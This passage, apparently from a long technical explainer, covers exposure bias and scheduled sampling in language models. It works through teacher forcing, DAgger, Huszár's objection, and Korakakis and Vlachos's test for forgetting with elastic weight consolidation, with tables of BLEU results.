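| Plain sampling | 39% | 0.19 |
| Sampling with more randomness (temperature 1.2) | 25% | 0.16 |

The choice of method doesn't affect $\epsilon$, which is computed only on prefixes from the expert, so the differences in excess error must come from the prefixes the model generates with each method. Repetition in the human text was 0.03. Greedy generation often got stuck in loops. In one example, GPT-2 wrote the same sentence about the end of a naval blockade over and over.

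Perplexity, the usual test of a language model, is calculated entirely from correct prefixes. In these results, its logarithm correlated almost perfectly with the error per step (0.9997) but much less with the average error in free-running generation (0.40). This seriously limits perplexity as a measure of the quality of a model's writing, but it is an advantage for detecting forgetting, because a change in how well the model copes with its own mistakes can't influence the score.

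### How far the two results conflict

Arora and colleagues object that earlier studies, including that of He and colleagues, relied on an informal definition of exposure bias. But much of the difference in size comes from what each group measured. He and colleagues mainly used plain sampling, so their result should be compared with Arora and colleagues' 39 per cent, not 61 or 70. They also stopped at much shorter lengths. In Arora and colleagues' data, the percentage grew almost in proportion to length. If it reached 39 per cent at the end, it would have been about 5 per cent over the first 60 tokens, and about 10 per cent at the 60th token, because later steps contribute more than the average. That is still several times the 1 to 3 per cent that He and colleagues found.

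The choice of distance could explain some of the remaining difference between the two studies. Arora and colleagues measured error with forward KL divergence, which has no upper limit, so a few very bad steps can dominate the total, whereas the distances in EB-C are bounded. He and colleagues also trained their small model on text from the same model they used as the standard, while Arora and colleagues compared GPT-2 with an expert that had received extra training on Wikipedia. Some of the excess error Arora and colleagues found may reflect that difference in training. Both groups also relied on a model to define the right next word after a strange prefix, where models are least reliable.

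The findings still conflict on one point, because an excess that grows in proportion to length should triple between 20 and 60 words, but He and colleagues saw no increase. Errors may accumulate noticeably only over longer texts, or mainly in measures that give great weight to rare, large errors. Self-recovery doesn't rule out accumulation, because a model can return to fluent prose and still get facts wrong. The passage about Headlam's successor was grammatical, but the scrambled prefix gave little indication of who the successor was.

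### Exposure bias in large language models

These older experiments used small models that had learned only from correct prefixes, while most current chatbots also learn from their own output through reinforcement learning. More recent work has mostly found that a model's own errors do matter, though how much depends heavily on the task.

Two 2026 studies found, as Arora and colleagues had, that the gap grows during generation. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* used 1,000 answers of more than 100 tokens to examine a model that had learned to imitate a larger one. The difference between the model's accumulated error on its own prefixes and on correct ones grew with length. *MemDLM* studied a diffusion language model, which starts from a fully masked answer and fills in words over many passes. The ratio of its loss on its own partly finished answers to its loss on correct ones rose steeply towards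 the end of generation.

Long answers can still succeed despite this growth. A well-known argument by the computer scientist Yann LeCun holds that if each token has a fixed chance $e$ of being wrong, the chance that $n$ tokens are all right is $(1-e)^n$. At an error rate of 1 per cent, the chance that 500 tokens are all right is 0.7 per cent. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) replies that the formula assumes independent errors, whereas a model can use the text it has already written, and error rates sometimes fall in the course of a text.

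Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested corrected prefixes in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong.

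When all the earlier answers were correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100. As the share of wrong answers rose, their accuracy fell. Increasing model size reduced the effect of long histories but not the effect of earlier errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly will continue a record full of errors with more errors. Shortening the history to include fewer of the model's old answers improved accuracy.

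The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering, whose accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to produce correct results instead of likely continuations, and their context no longer includes their reasoning from earlier turns. The task is artificial, and its earlier answers are easy to ignore, but earlier replies in ordinary conversations may often be easy to ignore too. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that replacing a model's earlier replies with one-sentence summaries often did no harm to later answers, and that keeping the full replies sometimes carried old errors forward.

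Reasoning offers less protection against errors in the reasoning itself. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) found that final accuracy was on average 40 per cent lower when the first step was wrong. This may partly reflect hard questions causing both early and late errors, but the drop was still 33 per cent among the easier questions. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) gives more direct evidence because it made models start from short, flawed beginnings. This lowered a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on competition mathematics by almost 20 percentage points. The loss fell to about 8 points when the model could share information between parallel attempts at the same problem.

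Models do recover from some of these errors. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) took failed solutions by Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, to problems from the 2026 AIME mathematics competition. It cut each solution at ten places and had the model continue 16 times from each cut. In the solutions shown, the model often reached the right answer from the early cuts, but after a certain point its success rate dropped sharply and stayed low. *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes how models tend to justify an early mistake after such a point instead of revising it. Cutting the text off before the mistake and restarting from there helped.

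Correct prefixes can also make a model look better than it is. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, examined methods that change single facts in a trained model. Researchers had usually tested these methods with teacher forcing and reported success rates of about 96 per cent, but the average was 38.5 per cent under realistic conditions. Several features of the old tests contributed to the gap, such as cutting off the output at the length of the right answer. Yang and colleagues also tested the effect of correct prefixes alone, using Llama-3-8b with task instructions in the prompt. Removing the prefixes lowered the score from 0.93 to 0.85 for one method (ROME) and from 0.41 to 0.04 for another (GRACE). *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) treats free-running generation as a core test.

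Part of the inflation arises because a correct prefix can give away the answer. Yang and colleagues ask, for example, who won the first Nobel Prize in physics. A model that doesn't know may still produce "Röntgen" when given "Wilhelm Conrad". A test for forgetting has the same weakness when the answers are short facts, because a model that has forgotten the fact may still complete the name. In a long translation, each correct word reveals much less of what follows.

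Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority*, attribute the failures to teacher forcing. They argue that a model never learns to recover from a wrong prediction because training replaces each one before the next step. The results of He and colleagues count against the strongest version of this claim, since a model trained only on correct prefixes returned to fluent text after a scrambled one. Recovering a sound line of reasoning is harder, and some developers now train models to do it. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026), for example, starts practice attempts partway through wrong answers, so the model has to recover from the errors.

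## Scheduled sampling: training on a mixture of correct and self-generated words

Scheduled sampling was an early method for training models to continue after their own mistakes. It mixes correct and self-generated words in the training prefixes. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) proposed raising the share of self-generated words as training goes on.

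### The algorithm

A number $a$ between 0 and 1 sets the chance that a word in the prefix is the human one.

1. Start with $a$ at or near 1, which is teacher forcing.
2. Go through a training sentence from left to right. At each position, the model predicts the next word from the prefix so far, and the training program adds the negative log-probability of the human word to the loss.
3. Flip a weighted coin. With probability $a$, append the human word to the prefix. Otherwise append the model's own word, which can be its most probable one or a random draw from its distribution.
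4. After a batch of sentences, adjust the parameters to lower the loss.
5. Reduce $a$ and continue with the next batch.

The loss is the same as in teacher forcing, except that it uses the mixed prefix. In the walk example, suppose the coin flip selects the model's word only at the third position.

| Step | Prefix | Word to learn | Coin | Word appended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (none) | I | human | I |
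| 2 | I | took | human | took |
| 3 | I took | a | model | long |
| 4 | I took long | long | human | long |
| 5 | I took long long | walk | | |

At step 4 the target word is a second "long", although a person continuing "I took long" would more likely write "walks".

Bengio and colleagues lower $a$ gradually because an untrained model's words are almost random, and learning from them would be slow. Late in training, the prefixes should resemble those the model will meet in use. They suggest three schedules, where $i$ counts the batches so far and $k$ and $c$ set the speed:

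$$\text{linear: } a=\max(a_{\min},\,k-ci)\qquad \text{exponential: } a=k^i\qquad \text{inverse sigmoid: } a=\frac{k}{k+e^{i/k}}$$

The settings below bring all three to about 0.5 at $i=30$.

| $i$ | Linear ($k=1$, $c=1/60$) | Exponential ($k=0.977$) | Inverse sigmoid ($k=12$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 15 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| 30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 45 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
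| 60 | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.07 |

The exponential schedule falls fastest at the start, when the model is weakest. The inverse sigmoid falls slowly at first and fastest in the middle.

### The original results

Bengio and colleagues first tested the method on image captions. They used a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one word at a time and keeps a running summary of it, and trained it on 75,000 photographs with five human captions each. Scheduled sampling raised BLEU from 28.8 to 30.6 and contributed to their winning entry in a 2015 captioning competition. When they inserted random vocabulary words instead of the model's own, the score was 29.2, so noise alone may account for a little of the gain. A model that saw only its own words throughout training scored 11.2. Flipping the coin once per caption instead of once per word worked just as badly, probably because errors accumulate when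 the model sees a whole caption of its own words early in training.

In a second test, the network had to produce the grammatical structure of a sentence. Scheduled sampling raised its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 86.54 to 88.08. With only 40,000 training sentences, Bengio and colleagues could not tell whether the method had helped by reducing exposure bias or by reducing overfitting.

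The third test, on speech, comes closest to testing for forgetting because it also measured errors with correct prefixes. The model assigned a sound label to each short frame of a recording, using the audio and the previous label.

| Training | $a$, start to end | Error with correct prefixes | Error in free-running generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 1 to 1 | 15.0% | 46.0% |
| Scheduled sampling | 0.9 to 0.5 | 19.8% | 42.0% |
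| Scheduled sampling | 0.5 to 0 | 34.1% | 35.0% |
| Scheduled sampling | 0.25 to 0 | 34.3% | 34.5% |
| Own labels only | 0 to 0 | 34.6% | 35.8% |

The same label often continues over several frames, so a model that always receives the correct previous label can do well by relying on those labels and neglecting the audio. This stops working when the labels are its own guesses. According to Bengio and colleagues, the model trained only on its own labels used the audio and effectively ignored its earlier predictions, which is why its two error rates are almost equal.

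A model that started at $a=0.25$ had little practice with correct prefixes, so its high error with them may mean that it never learned to use them, not that it forgot how. Korakakis and Vlachos later avoided this ambiguity by applying scheduled sampling to models already trained with teacher forcing.

### DAgger and the missing expert

Robotics researchers had faced the same mismatch earlier. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). A learner first imitates an expert's demonstrations, for example of steering a car in a racing game. Then the learner drives, and the expert gives the correct action for every situation the learner encountered. The learner retrains on these answers together with all the earlier data, and the cycle repeats. The expert may also do some of the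 driving in early rounds, and this share shrinks over time, much as $a$ does.

Plain imitation can lead to as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps, a limit that Arora and colleagues later applied to text. With DAgger, the extra loss grows only with $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the error rate in situations the learner itself reaches and $u$ is the most loss that one mistake can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. For an error rate of 0.001, 100 steps and $u = 2$, the first expression is 10 and the second is 0.2. If one mistake can ruin the rest of the run, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and DAgger's advantage disappears.

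Scheduled sampling trains the model on prefixes that include its own words, but it has no expert to supply the right next word. Instead, it uses the next word of the original sentence, whatever the model has just written. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging the Gap between Training and Inference for Neural Machine Translation*, trace this shortcut to Data as Demonstrator, a method for predicting time series that pairs each predicted value with the next true value. This is often reasonable for a temperature or a position, because a slightly wrong prediction is still close to the true state, so the true next state is nearly the right answer. In a sentence, however, the original next word may not fit after a different word. Zhang and colleagues give the reference translation "We should comply with the rule". If the model writes "abide" instead of "comply", the training target is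 still "with", so the model learns to write "abide with the rule".

On-policy distillation brings back the expert by using a stronger model as the teacher. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) shows that one version of this method has the same training objective as DAgger. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) mixes teacher and student turns when training software-engineering agents, and finds consistent gains over SFT for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

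### Huszár's objection

The ill-fitting targets have a consequence that more data cannot repair. Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, demonstrated it for sequences of two symbols. Let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be the true overall frequencies of first and second words, $P(\cdot\mid z)$ the true distribution of the second word after first word $z$, and $Q$ the model's version of each. With unlimited data, scheduled sampling at a fixed $a$ minimises

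$$\mathrm{KL}(P_1\|Q_1)+a\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim P_1}\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid z)\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid z)\big)+(1-a)\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q_1}\mathrm{KL}\big(P_2\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid z)\big)$$

The first term is for predicting the first word. The second covers the cases where the model sees the human first word, and it is smallest when the model learns the true conditional probabilities. The third covers the cases where the model sees its own first word. That word is independent of the sentence that supplies the target, so the targets follow the overall frequencies $P_2$, whatever $z$ is.

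For each $z$, the best prediction is an average of the two targets, weighted by how often each occurs with $z$. Bengio and colleagues did not pass gradients through the sampled words, so the first term alone determines what the model learns about first words, and a sufficiently flexible model ends up with $Q_1=P_1$. The weights are then simply $a$ and $1-a$:

$$Q^*(\cdot\mid z)=a\,P(\cdot\mid z)+(1-a)\,P_2$$

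In a toy language, every sentence starts with "hot" or "cold", equally often, and ends with "tea" or "milk". "Tea" follows "hot" 90 per cent of the time and "cold" 10 per cent of the time, so half of all sentences end in "tea". At $a=0.5$, out of every 100 training cases in which the model sees "hot", 50 have "hot" as the human word, and 45 of these end in "tea". In the other 50, the model supplied "hot" itself and the real sentence began with either word equally often, so 25 end in "tea". The best prediction for the probability of "tea" after "hot" is therefore 70 per cent.

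| $a$ | Best prediction of "tea" after "hot" | After "cold" | Share of "cold tea" in generated sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 15% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% |

A model that already matches the language perfectly would get worse under this training. At $a=0.5$, it can lower its average loss on the second word from 0.76 to 0.61 by moving its prediction after "hot" from 0.9 to 0.7. At $a=0$, the loss is lowest when the model ignores the first word. Huszár suggests that with longer sequences the model would learn which words are common at each position and use its memory only as "a simple counter".

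A two-word sentence is an extreme case, because replacing the first word leaves nothing of the human prefix. In a longer sentence, the remaining human words still help to predict the target. With a four-word prefix and $a=0.5$, the chance that all four human words are replaced is only 1 in 16, but it approaches 1 as $a$ approaches zero.

Scheduled sampling won a competition despite having what Huszár considered the wrong objective. One possible explanation he gave was that training had stopped before the model reached the optimum, and that the changing $a$ and the choice of stopping point happened to produce a better model.

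### What a source sentence changes

In captioning and translation, the model also receives an image or a source sentence, $x$, which is correct however bad the prefix is. The best prediction becomes

$$Q^*(\cdot\mid z,x)=a\,P(\cdot\mid z,x)+(1-a)\,P(\cdot\mid x)$$

The model can still lose the information that the prefix adds to the source, but no more. Suppose the source alone makes "rule" 96 per cent likely at some position, and the correct prefix raises this to 98 per cent. At $a=0.5$, the optimal prediction is 97 per cent, so the model loses only one percentage point.

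The loss is larger where the source allows several wordings. If half of all translators write "comply with" and half write "abide by", the source alone gives "with" a probability of 0.5, while a preceding "comply" makes it certain. At $a=0.5$, the best prediction after "comply" is 0.75 for "with" and 0.25 for "by", so a quarter of the translations that use "comply" would contain "comply by". The model is therefore most at risk of losing its ability to make neighbouring words agree.

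Korakakis and Vlachos checked whether real translation models behave this way. They used layerwise relevance propagation, which traces each prediction back through the network to estimate the shares contributed by source words and prefix words. In a Transformer trained with teacher forcing, the source's share fell as the prefix grew longer. After scheduled sampling it fell less, both with the model's own prefixes and with random ones unrelated to the source. They conclude that Huszár was right that the prefix loses influence, but they consider this useful in translation, where the source is correct even when the prefix is wrong. They also measured a drawback, which is that the model predicts worse when the prefix is correct.

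### Mixed results in translation

Scheduled sampling is harder to apply to transformers. Under teacher forcing, they process all positions of a sentence at once because every prefix is known in advance, but the original algorithm has to produce the words one by one. Mihaylova and Martins (2019), in *Scheduled Sampling for Transformers*, used two passes. The first predicts every word from correct prefixes, and the second learns from prefixes that mix these predictions with the human words. This is faster but less realistic, since each inserted word is predicted from a correct prefix. In the walk example, the first pass could produce "I took long long walk", but never "I took long time ago".

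Inserting the model's most probable word lowered BLEU from teacher forcing's 29.62 to 20.57 for German to English, and from 19.46 to 15.13 for Japanese to English. Mihaylova and Martins got much better results by inserting a weighted average of the numerical representations of several candidate words. The variant with the best validation score reached 29.48 for German, slightly below teacher forcing, and 20.24 for Japanese, slightly above it. Backpropagating through both passes or lowering $a$ too quickly made the results worse.

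Zhang and colleagues had more success by choosing the replacement words at the level of the whole sentence. Their model generated several candidate translations of each training sentence, all forced to the same length as the human translation. They took the replacement words from the candidate with the highest BLEU score against the human translation. A candidate that shares many word sequences with the human translation is more likely to fit the next word of that translation, although a mixed prefix can still be ungrammatical. They also added random noise to the model's word selection to vary the candidates.

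| Model and languages | Teacher forcing | Word-level sampling | Sentence-level sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, Chinese–English | 37.73 | 38.94 | 40.09 |
| Recurrent, English–German | 25.82 | 26.50 | 27.41 |
| Transformer, Chinese–English | 47.21 | 47.75 | 48.72 |
| Transformer, English–German | 27.34 | 28.05 | 28.65 |

For the recurrent model on Chinese, choosing whole sentences scored 0.62 points higher than word-level sampling, and adding noise raised the score by another 0.53. Zhang and colleagues report that their model gave 65 per cent of the reference words a higher probability than the baseline did, and they take this as evidence that the gains came from reducing exposure bias. But any better translation model would tend to do that, whether or not it handled its own errors better.

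Korakakis and Vlachos repeated the comparison with two model types and four language pairs, training each model five times. Ordinary scheduled sampling beat teacher forcing in all eight cases, by 0.33 to 0.94 BLEU, and the sentence-level version added another 0.24 to 0.65. Starting from a fully trained model may have helped, since the words it generates are sensible from the first step.

### Use since 2025

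Scheduled sampling remains in use, mainly in specialised models. In *Predicting Through Generation*, Kowsher, Prottasha and colleagues (2025) applied it to Llama language models that answer classification questions or predict numbers. One 7-billion-parameter model averaged 79.67 per cent accuracy on eight classification tests, against 76.63 with ordinary fine-tuning on the answers. Their system also has an extra output layer and a new loss, so it is unknown how much of the improvement comes from scheduled sampling. They describe choosing between the whole correct answer and the whole generated answer, the approach that failed for Bengio and colleagues, but they start from a pretrained model and the answers are short.

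Several recent versions keep using correct inputs throughout training. *CAFE* (2026), a system that reconstructs missing channels in biological recordings, keeps the sampling rate constant at 0.95 and takes its self-generated inputs from the previous round of training. *AURAL* (2026), a speech model, calculates one loss on correct inputs and another on predicted ones. The weight of the second loss rises from 0 to 1 over 500 updates, while the first keeps its full weight. Others, such as *RQ-Reg* (2026), follow the 2015 method more closely. *RQ-Reg* uses the inverse-sigmoid schedule in a recommender system.

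Scheduled sampling suits physical simulation better than language, for the same reason that Data as Demonstrator was workable. *SMORE* (2026) uses it for learned simulators of physical equations. Jeong, Khanal and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling*, trained a Transformer to predict pressures, temperatures and water levels over a 72-hour reactor accident. They replaced only the most recent set of input values with the model's own predictions, and the probability of doing so rose to 0.5. Compared with teacher forcing, the average error in free-running prediction fell by 38 per cent, while the error with correct inputs hardly changed. The share of simulations that did worse than a constant guess fell from 9.7 to 3.2 per cent.

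In the speech experiment, by contrast, free-running output improved but prediction from correct prefixes became much worse. The way Jeong and colleagues chose the final model may partly explain the difference. They kept the version with the lowest error on correct inputs, which would exclude versions that had become bad at predicting from them. Their two training procedures also differed in batch size and stopping rules, so scheduled sampling may not account for all of the improvement.

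In video generation, the main difficulty is again the lack of an expert. *Sparse Forcing* (2026) points out that the usual loss would need the correct next frame for a history the model generated, and such frames generally don't exist. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Training for Autoregressive Video Diffusion via Self-Resampling*, simulate the model's errors on the earlier frames of training videos. Self Forcing instead trains on fully self-generated histories, with a loss that needs no real video. According to *Rolling Forcing* (2025), Self Forcing reduces exposure bias, but errors still accumulate severely in videos longer than those used in training.

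## The 2021 test for forgetting after scheduled sampling

Scheduled sampling often slightly improves a translation model's ordinary BLEU score, but Korakakis and Vlachos found a large loss when they tested such models with correct prefixes. After scheduled sampling, their German–English Transformer rose from 34.08 to 34.65 BLEU in free-running generation, but fell from 35.96 to 29.84 when every prefix came from the human translation. They concluded that the model had partly forgotten how to continue a correct sentence. The work dates from 2021, and they published the final version in December 2022.

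### Two tasks with the same answers

Forgetting requires an old task and a new one. Korakakis and Vlachos treat scheduled sampling as gradual fine-tuning on the model's own predictions, which lets them define both tasks on the same translated sentences. In the old task, the model predicts the next word of the human translation from a human-written prefix. In the new task, it predicts the same word from a prefix that it wrote partly or entirely itself.

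Korakakis and Vlachos trained Transformers and LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, which are recurrent networks designed to retain information over many steps) to translate German or Vietnamese into English. Each model learned first with teacher forcing and then with scheduled sampling on the inverse sigmoid schedule, which had worked better than the linear and exponential ones. They chose the settings by performance on validation data and averaged the results over five runs with different random seeds.

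To test for forgetting, they used the procedure of Wu and colleagues, supplied the human prefix at every step of inference, and compared the scores with those of models trained with teacher forcing alone.

The more often the model's words differ from the human ones, the more the new task differs from the old one. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-Aware Scheduled Sampling for Neural Machine Translation*, observed that most predicted words matched the human words, so scheduled sampling tends to revert to teacher forcing. To counter this, they inserted deliberately noisier words wherever the model was confident. Fine-tuning would cause little forgetting if their observation held in every setting, but Korakakis and Vlachos drew the replacement words at random from the model's probabilities, which produces more differences than always taking the most probable word.

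A single difference between the model's output and the human translation can also misalign the later targets. Xu, Niu and Carpuat (2019), in *Differentiable Sampling with Flexible Reference Word Order for Neural Machine Translation*, point out that scheduled sampling pairs the model's words with the human ones only by position. Suppose the human translation is "yesterday I took a walk" and the model starts with "I". The second target is also "I", so the model is trained to repeat the word.

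### The gap within a model and the loss between models

The BLEU scores follow the same pattern in all four settings. "Before" scores are for the model trained with teacher forcing alone, and "after" scores are for the model once it has also been trained with scheduled sampling.

| Model and languages | Free-running, before | Correct prefixes, before | Free-running, after | Correct prefixes, after |
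|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, German–English | 26.72 | 28.67 | 27.35 | 23.59 |
| LSTM, Vietnamese–English | 22.64 | 24.98 | 23.58 | 18.92 |
| Transformer, German–English | 34.08 | 35.96 | 34.65 | 29.84 |
| Transformer, Vietnamese–English | 27.13 | 29.14 | 27.57 | 22.42 |

Correct prefixes helped every model before scheduled sampling and hurt every model after it. The gap is a model's score with correct prefixes minus its free-running score. The loss is how much the score with correct prefixes dropped after scheduled sampling. For the German–English Transformer, the gap went from +1.88 to −4.81, and the loss was 6.12.

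Let $F$ be the free-running score, $C$ the score with correct prefixes and $G=C-F$ the gap. Since $F=C-G$, the changes from before to after must satisfy

$$\Delta F=\Delta C-\Delta G$$

| Model and languages | Gap before | Gap after | Change in gap ($\Delta G$) | Change with correct prefixes ($\Delta C$) | Change in free-running BLEU ($\Delta F$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, German–English | +1.95 | −3.76 | −5.71 | −5.08 | +0.63 |
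| LSTM, Vietnamese–English | +2.34 | −4.66 | −7.00 | −6.06 | +0.94 |
| Transformer, German–English | +1.88 | −4.81 | −6.69 | −6.12 | +0.57 |
| Transformer, Vietnamese–English | +2.01 | −5.15 | −7.16 | −6.72 | +0.44 |

For the German–English Transformer, −6.12 − (−6.69) = +0.57. This equation is true by definition, so it can't be used to identify causes, but it shows how a small gain in ordinary BLEU can hide a large loss. The invented Model C in the first section had the same pattern.

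The gap shrinks when a model does better with its own words as the prefix, but also when it does worse with correct prefixes, so the change in the gap does not measure how much exposure bias fell. Here the lower score with correct prefixes accounts for 87 to 94 per cent of the change, and better translations account for the rest.

Korakakis and Vlachos define forgetting as the loss, which compares the two models, but the evidence they quote is the gap after scheduled sampling, 3.76 to 5.15 points. In these experiments, that gap understates the loss by 1.3 to 1.6 points. In others, it could miss forgetting or suggest it where there was none. If a model's scores fell by 6 points both with correct prefixes and when free-running, the gap would stay the same despite serious forgetting. If the free-running score rose by 6 points and the score with correct prefixes didn't change, a gap of +2 would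 become −4 even though the model had forgotten nothing.

The losses are 17 to 24 per cent of the original scores with correct prefixes. They are also many times larger than the variation between runs, at least in free-running generation, where the standard deviations were 0.15 to 0.33. The gains in ordinary BLEU are less certain. Xu and colleagues trained recurrent models on the same two language pairs in the same two stages, also with five seeds. Scheduled sampling raised their scores by only 0.06 for German and 0.38 for Vietnamese, and lowered the score for English to German by 0.08.

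Korakakis and Vlachos also varied the number of candidate translations that the model keeps while it writes. A method that reduces exposure bias should help most when the model keeps few candidates, because the model then has fewer chances to escape an early error. Scheduled sampling showed no such clear pattern. They did find that models trained with teacher forcing alone lost the most quality on long sentences, where errors have more time to accumulate.

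### Where the predictions come from

Scheduled sampling, as already noted, makes a Transformer rely more on the source sentence and less on the prefix. To measure this, Korakakis and Vlachos used a method that Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, had adapted to Transformers. It starts with the score of the predicted word and passes it back through the network, layer by layer. Each unit divides its share among the units that feed into it, in proportion to their positive contributions. If one source word contributes 3 to a unit, one prefix word contributes 1 and another contributes −2, the source word receives three quarters of the unit's share and the first prefix word one quarter. Nothing disappears on the way, so at every step $t$

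$$\sum_i r_t(x_i)+\sum_{j<t}r_t(y_j)=1$$

where $r_t(x_i)$ is the share of source word $x_i$ and $r_t(y_j)$ the share of prefix word $y_j$.

Korakakis and Vlachos averaged these shares over 100 sentence pairs of matching length from each test set. They gave the Transformers two kinds of prefix, the model's own output and fluent sentences unrelated to the source. A model that ignored its prefix should show about the same source share for both. After scheduled sampling, the source's share still fell as the prefix grew, but less than before, so the model was not ignoring its prefix entirely.

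Greater reliance on the source is consistent with the gain in free-running BLEU, because ordinary models can easily come to rely too little on it. Voita and colleagues found that an unrelated prefix of even one word sharply reduced the source's share of influence on predictions at all later positions. The model can then produce a fluent sentence that has little to do with the source.

The analysis explains the loss less well. Voita and colleagues found that the source share also rises when a model has more training data, so a larger share is not in itself a sign of damage. The share also rose when they replaced 10 per cent of the target words in training with random ones, so the rise doesn't require self-generated words. Korakakis and Vlachos did not measure the shares with correct prefixes, the condition in which the loss appears.

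Voita and colleagues found that an ordinary translation model used the source less after human prefixes than after its own. They suggest that a model's own translations are easier to continue because they have fewer rare words, simpler grammar and less reordering than human ones. If so, scheduled sampling replaces difficult prefixes with easier ones, and the model may get worse at continuing the difficult ones because it trains on them less.

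### The repair with elastic weight consolidation

If fine-tuning damages parameters that matter for correct prefixes, protecting those parameters should reduce forgetting. Korakakis and Vlachos therefore added an EWC penalty to scheduled sampling that discouraged important parameters from moving away from their values at the end of teacher forcing. They estimated importance with the empirical Fisher information, a variant that uses the gradient for the human-written word instead of one sampled from the model.

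Thompson, Gwinnup and colleagues had already used EWC in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting During Domain Adaptation of Neural Machine Translation* while adapting general translation models to a particular domain. It preserved most of the general performance that the models would otherwise have lost in continued training, without making translation in the new domain worse.

With scheduled sampling, EWC repaired much of the loss but not all of it. The last column shows ordinary BLEU with EWC.

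| Model and languages | Correct prefixes, without EWC | Correct prefixes, with EWC | Remaining loss | Share of loss recovered | Free-running, with EWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, German–English | 23.59 | 26.90 | 1.77 | 65% | 27.97 |
| LSTM, Vietnamese–English | 18.92 | 22.93 | 2.05 | 66% | 24.31 |
| Transformer, German–English | 29.84 | 33.17 | 2.79 | 54% | 35.19 |
| Transformer, Vietnamese–English | 22.42 | 26.05 | 3.09 | 54% | 28.16 |

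For the German–English Transformer, the loss shrank from 6.12 to 2.79, while ordinary BLEU rose from 34.65 to 35.19. All four gaps stayed negative, ranging from −1.07 to −2.11, so these models still scored lower with correct prefixes than with their own.

Scores with correct prefixes rose by 3.31 to 4.01 points. Korakakis and Vlachos give the improvement as 2.69 to 3.28 points, but those figures are the changes in the gap between these scores and ordinary BLEU. The gap changed by less because ordinary BLEU also rose. For the German–English Transformer, the gap changed by 2.79 points, which happens to equal the remaining loss.

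They also tried EWC on two larger datasets, English–German and English–French, where it raised the ordinary BLEU of scheduled sampling by 0.42 to 0.60 points. Scheduled sampling with EWC beat the sentence-level sampling of Zhang and colleagues in seven of eight comparisons, and adding EWC to that method improved all eight scores.

Human raters scored the Transformers' translations of 100 German–English sentences on a scale from 1 to 5. Average adequacy, or how well a translation keeps the meaning, was 4.23 after ordinary training, 4.35 after scheduled sampling and 4.41 with EWC. Average fluency was 4.69, 4.78 and 4.82, respectively. The additional gains from EWC, 0.06 for adequacy and 0.04 for fluency, are too small to mean much with 100 sentences. The raters judged ordinary translations, so their scores don't measure the loss with correct prefixes.

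EWC makes training more demanding. Before fine-tuning, the trained model has to process sentences with human prefixes to estimate each parameter's importance. Fine-tuning then requires storing two extra numbers for every parameter, its old value and its importance. The strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, must also be chosen. On German–English, though, every combination of $\lambda$ and schedule speed that Korakakis and Vlachos tried did better than scheduled sampling alone. They accept that a well-chosen schedule could in principle strike the same balance, but found $\lambda$ much easier to tune.

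### What BLEU measures when every prefix is correct

When a model is given correct prefixes, it guesses each word separately, and BLEU scores the string of guesses as if it were a sentence. Suppose the human translation is again "yesterday I took a walk", and three models would all write "I took a walk yesterday" in free-running generation. The models differ only in how much they use the prefix. The BLEU scores below count sequences of up to three words.

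| Model | Output with correct prefixes | Next words predicted correctly | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the prefix | I took a walk yesterday | 0 of 5 | 79 |
| Follows the prefix | I I took a walk | 4 of 5 | 74 |
| Partly follows the prefix | I took took a walk | 3 of 5 | 58 |

The model that predicts no word correctly gets the highest score, because BLEU doesn't check whether a word is in the right position. The last model makes only one more mistake than the model above it but scores about 15 points lower, because the mistake breaks up longer matching sequences. All three would score 79 in free-running generation, so the last model's gap is −21. Scheduled sampling makes models rely less on the prefix without ignoring it, so something similar may have happened to the real models.

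Korakakis and Vlachos's models also predict pieces of words, which can make the output even odder. If the human translation has "com" + "plying" and the model would produce "ab" + "iding" on its own, it may predict "ab" and then, after "ab" is corrected to "com", predict "plying". The output is then "abplying", which matches neither word.

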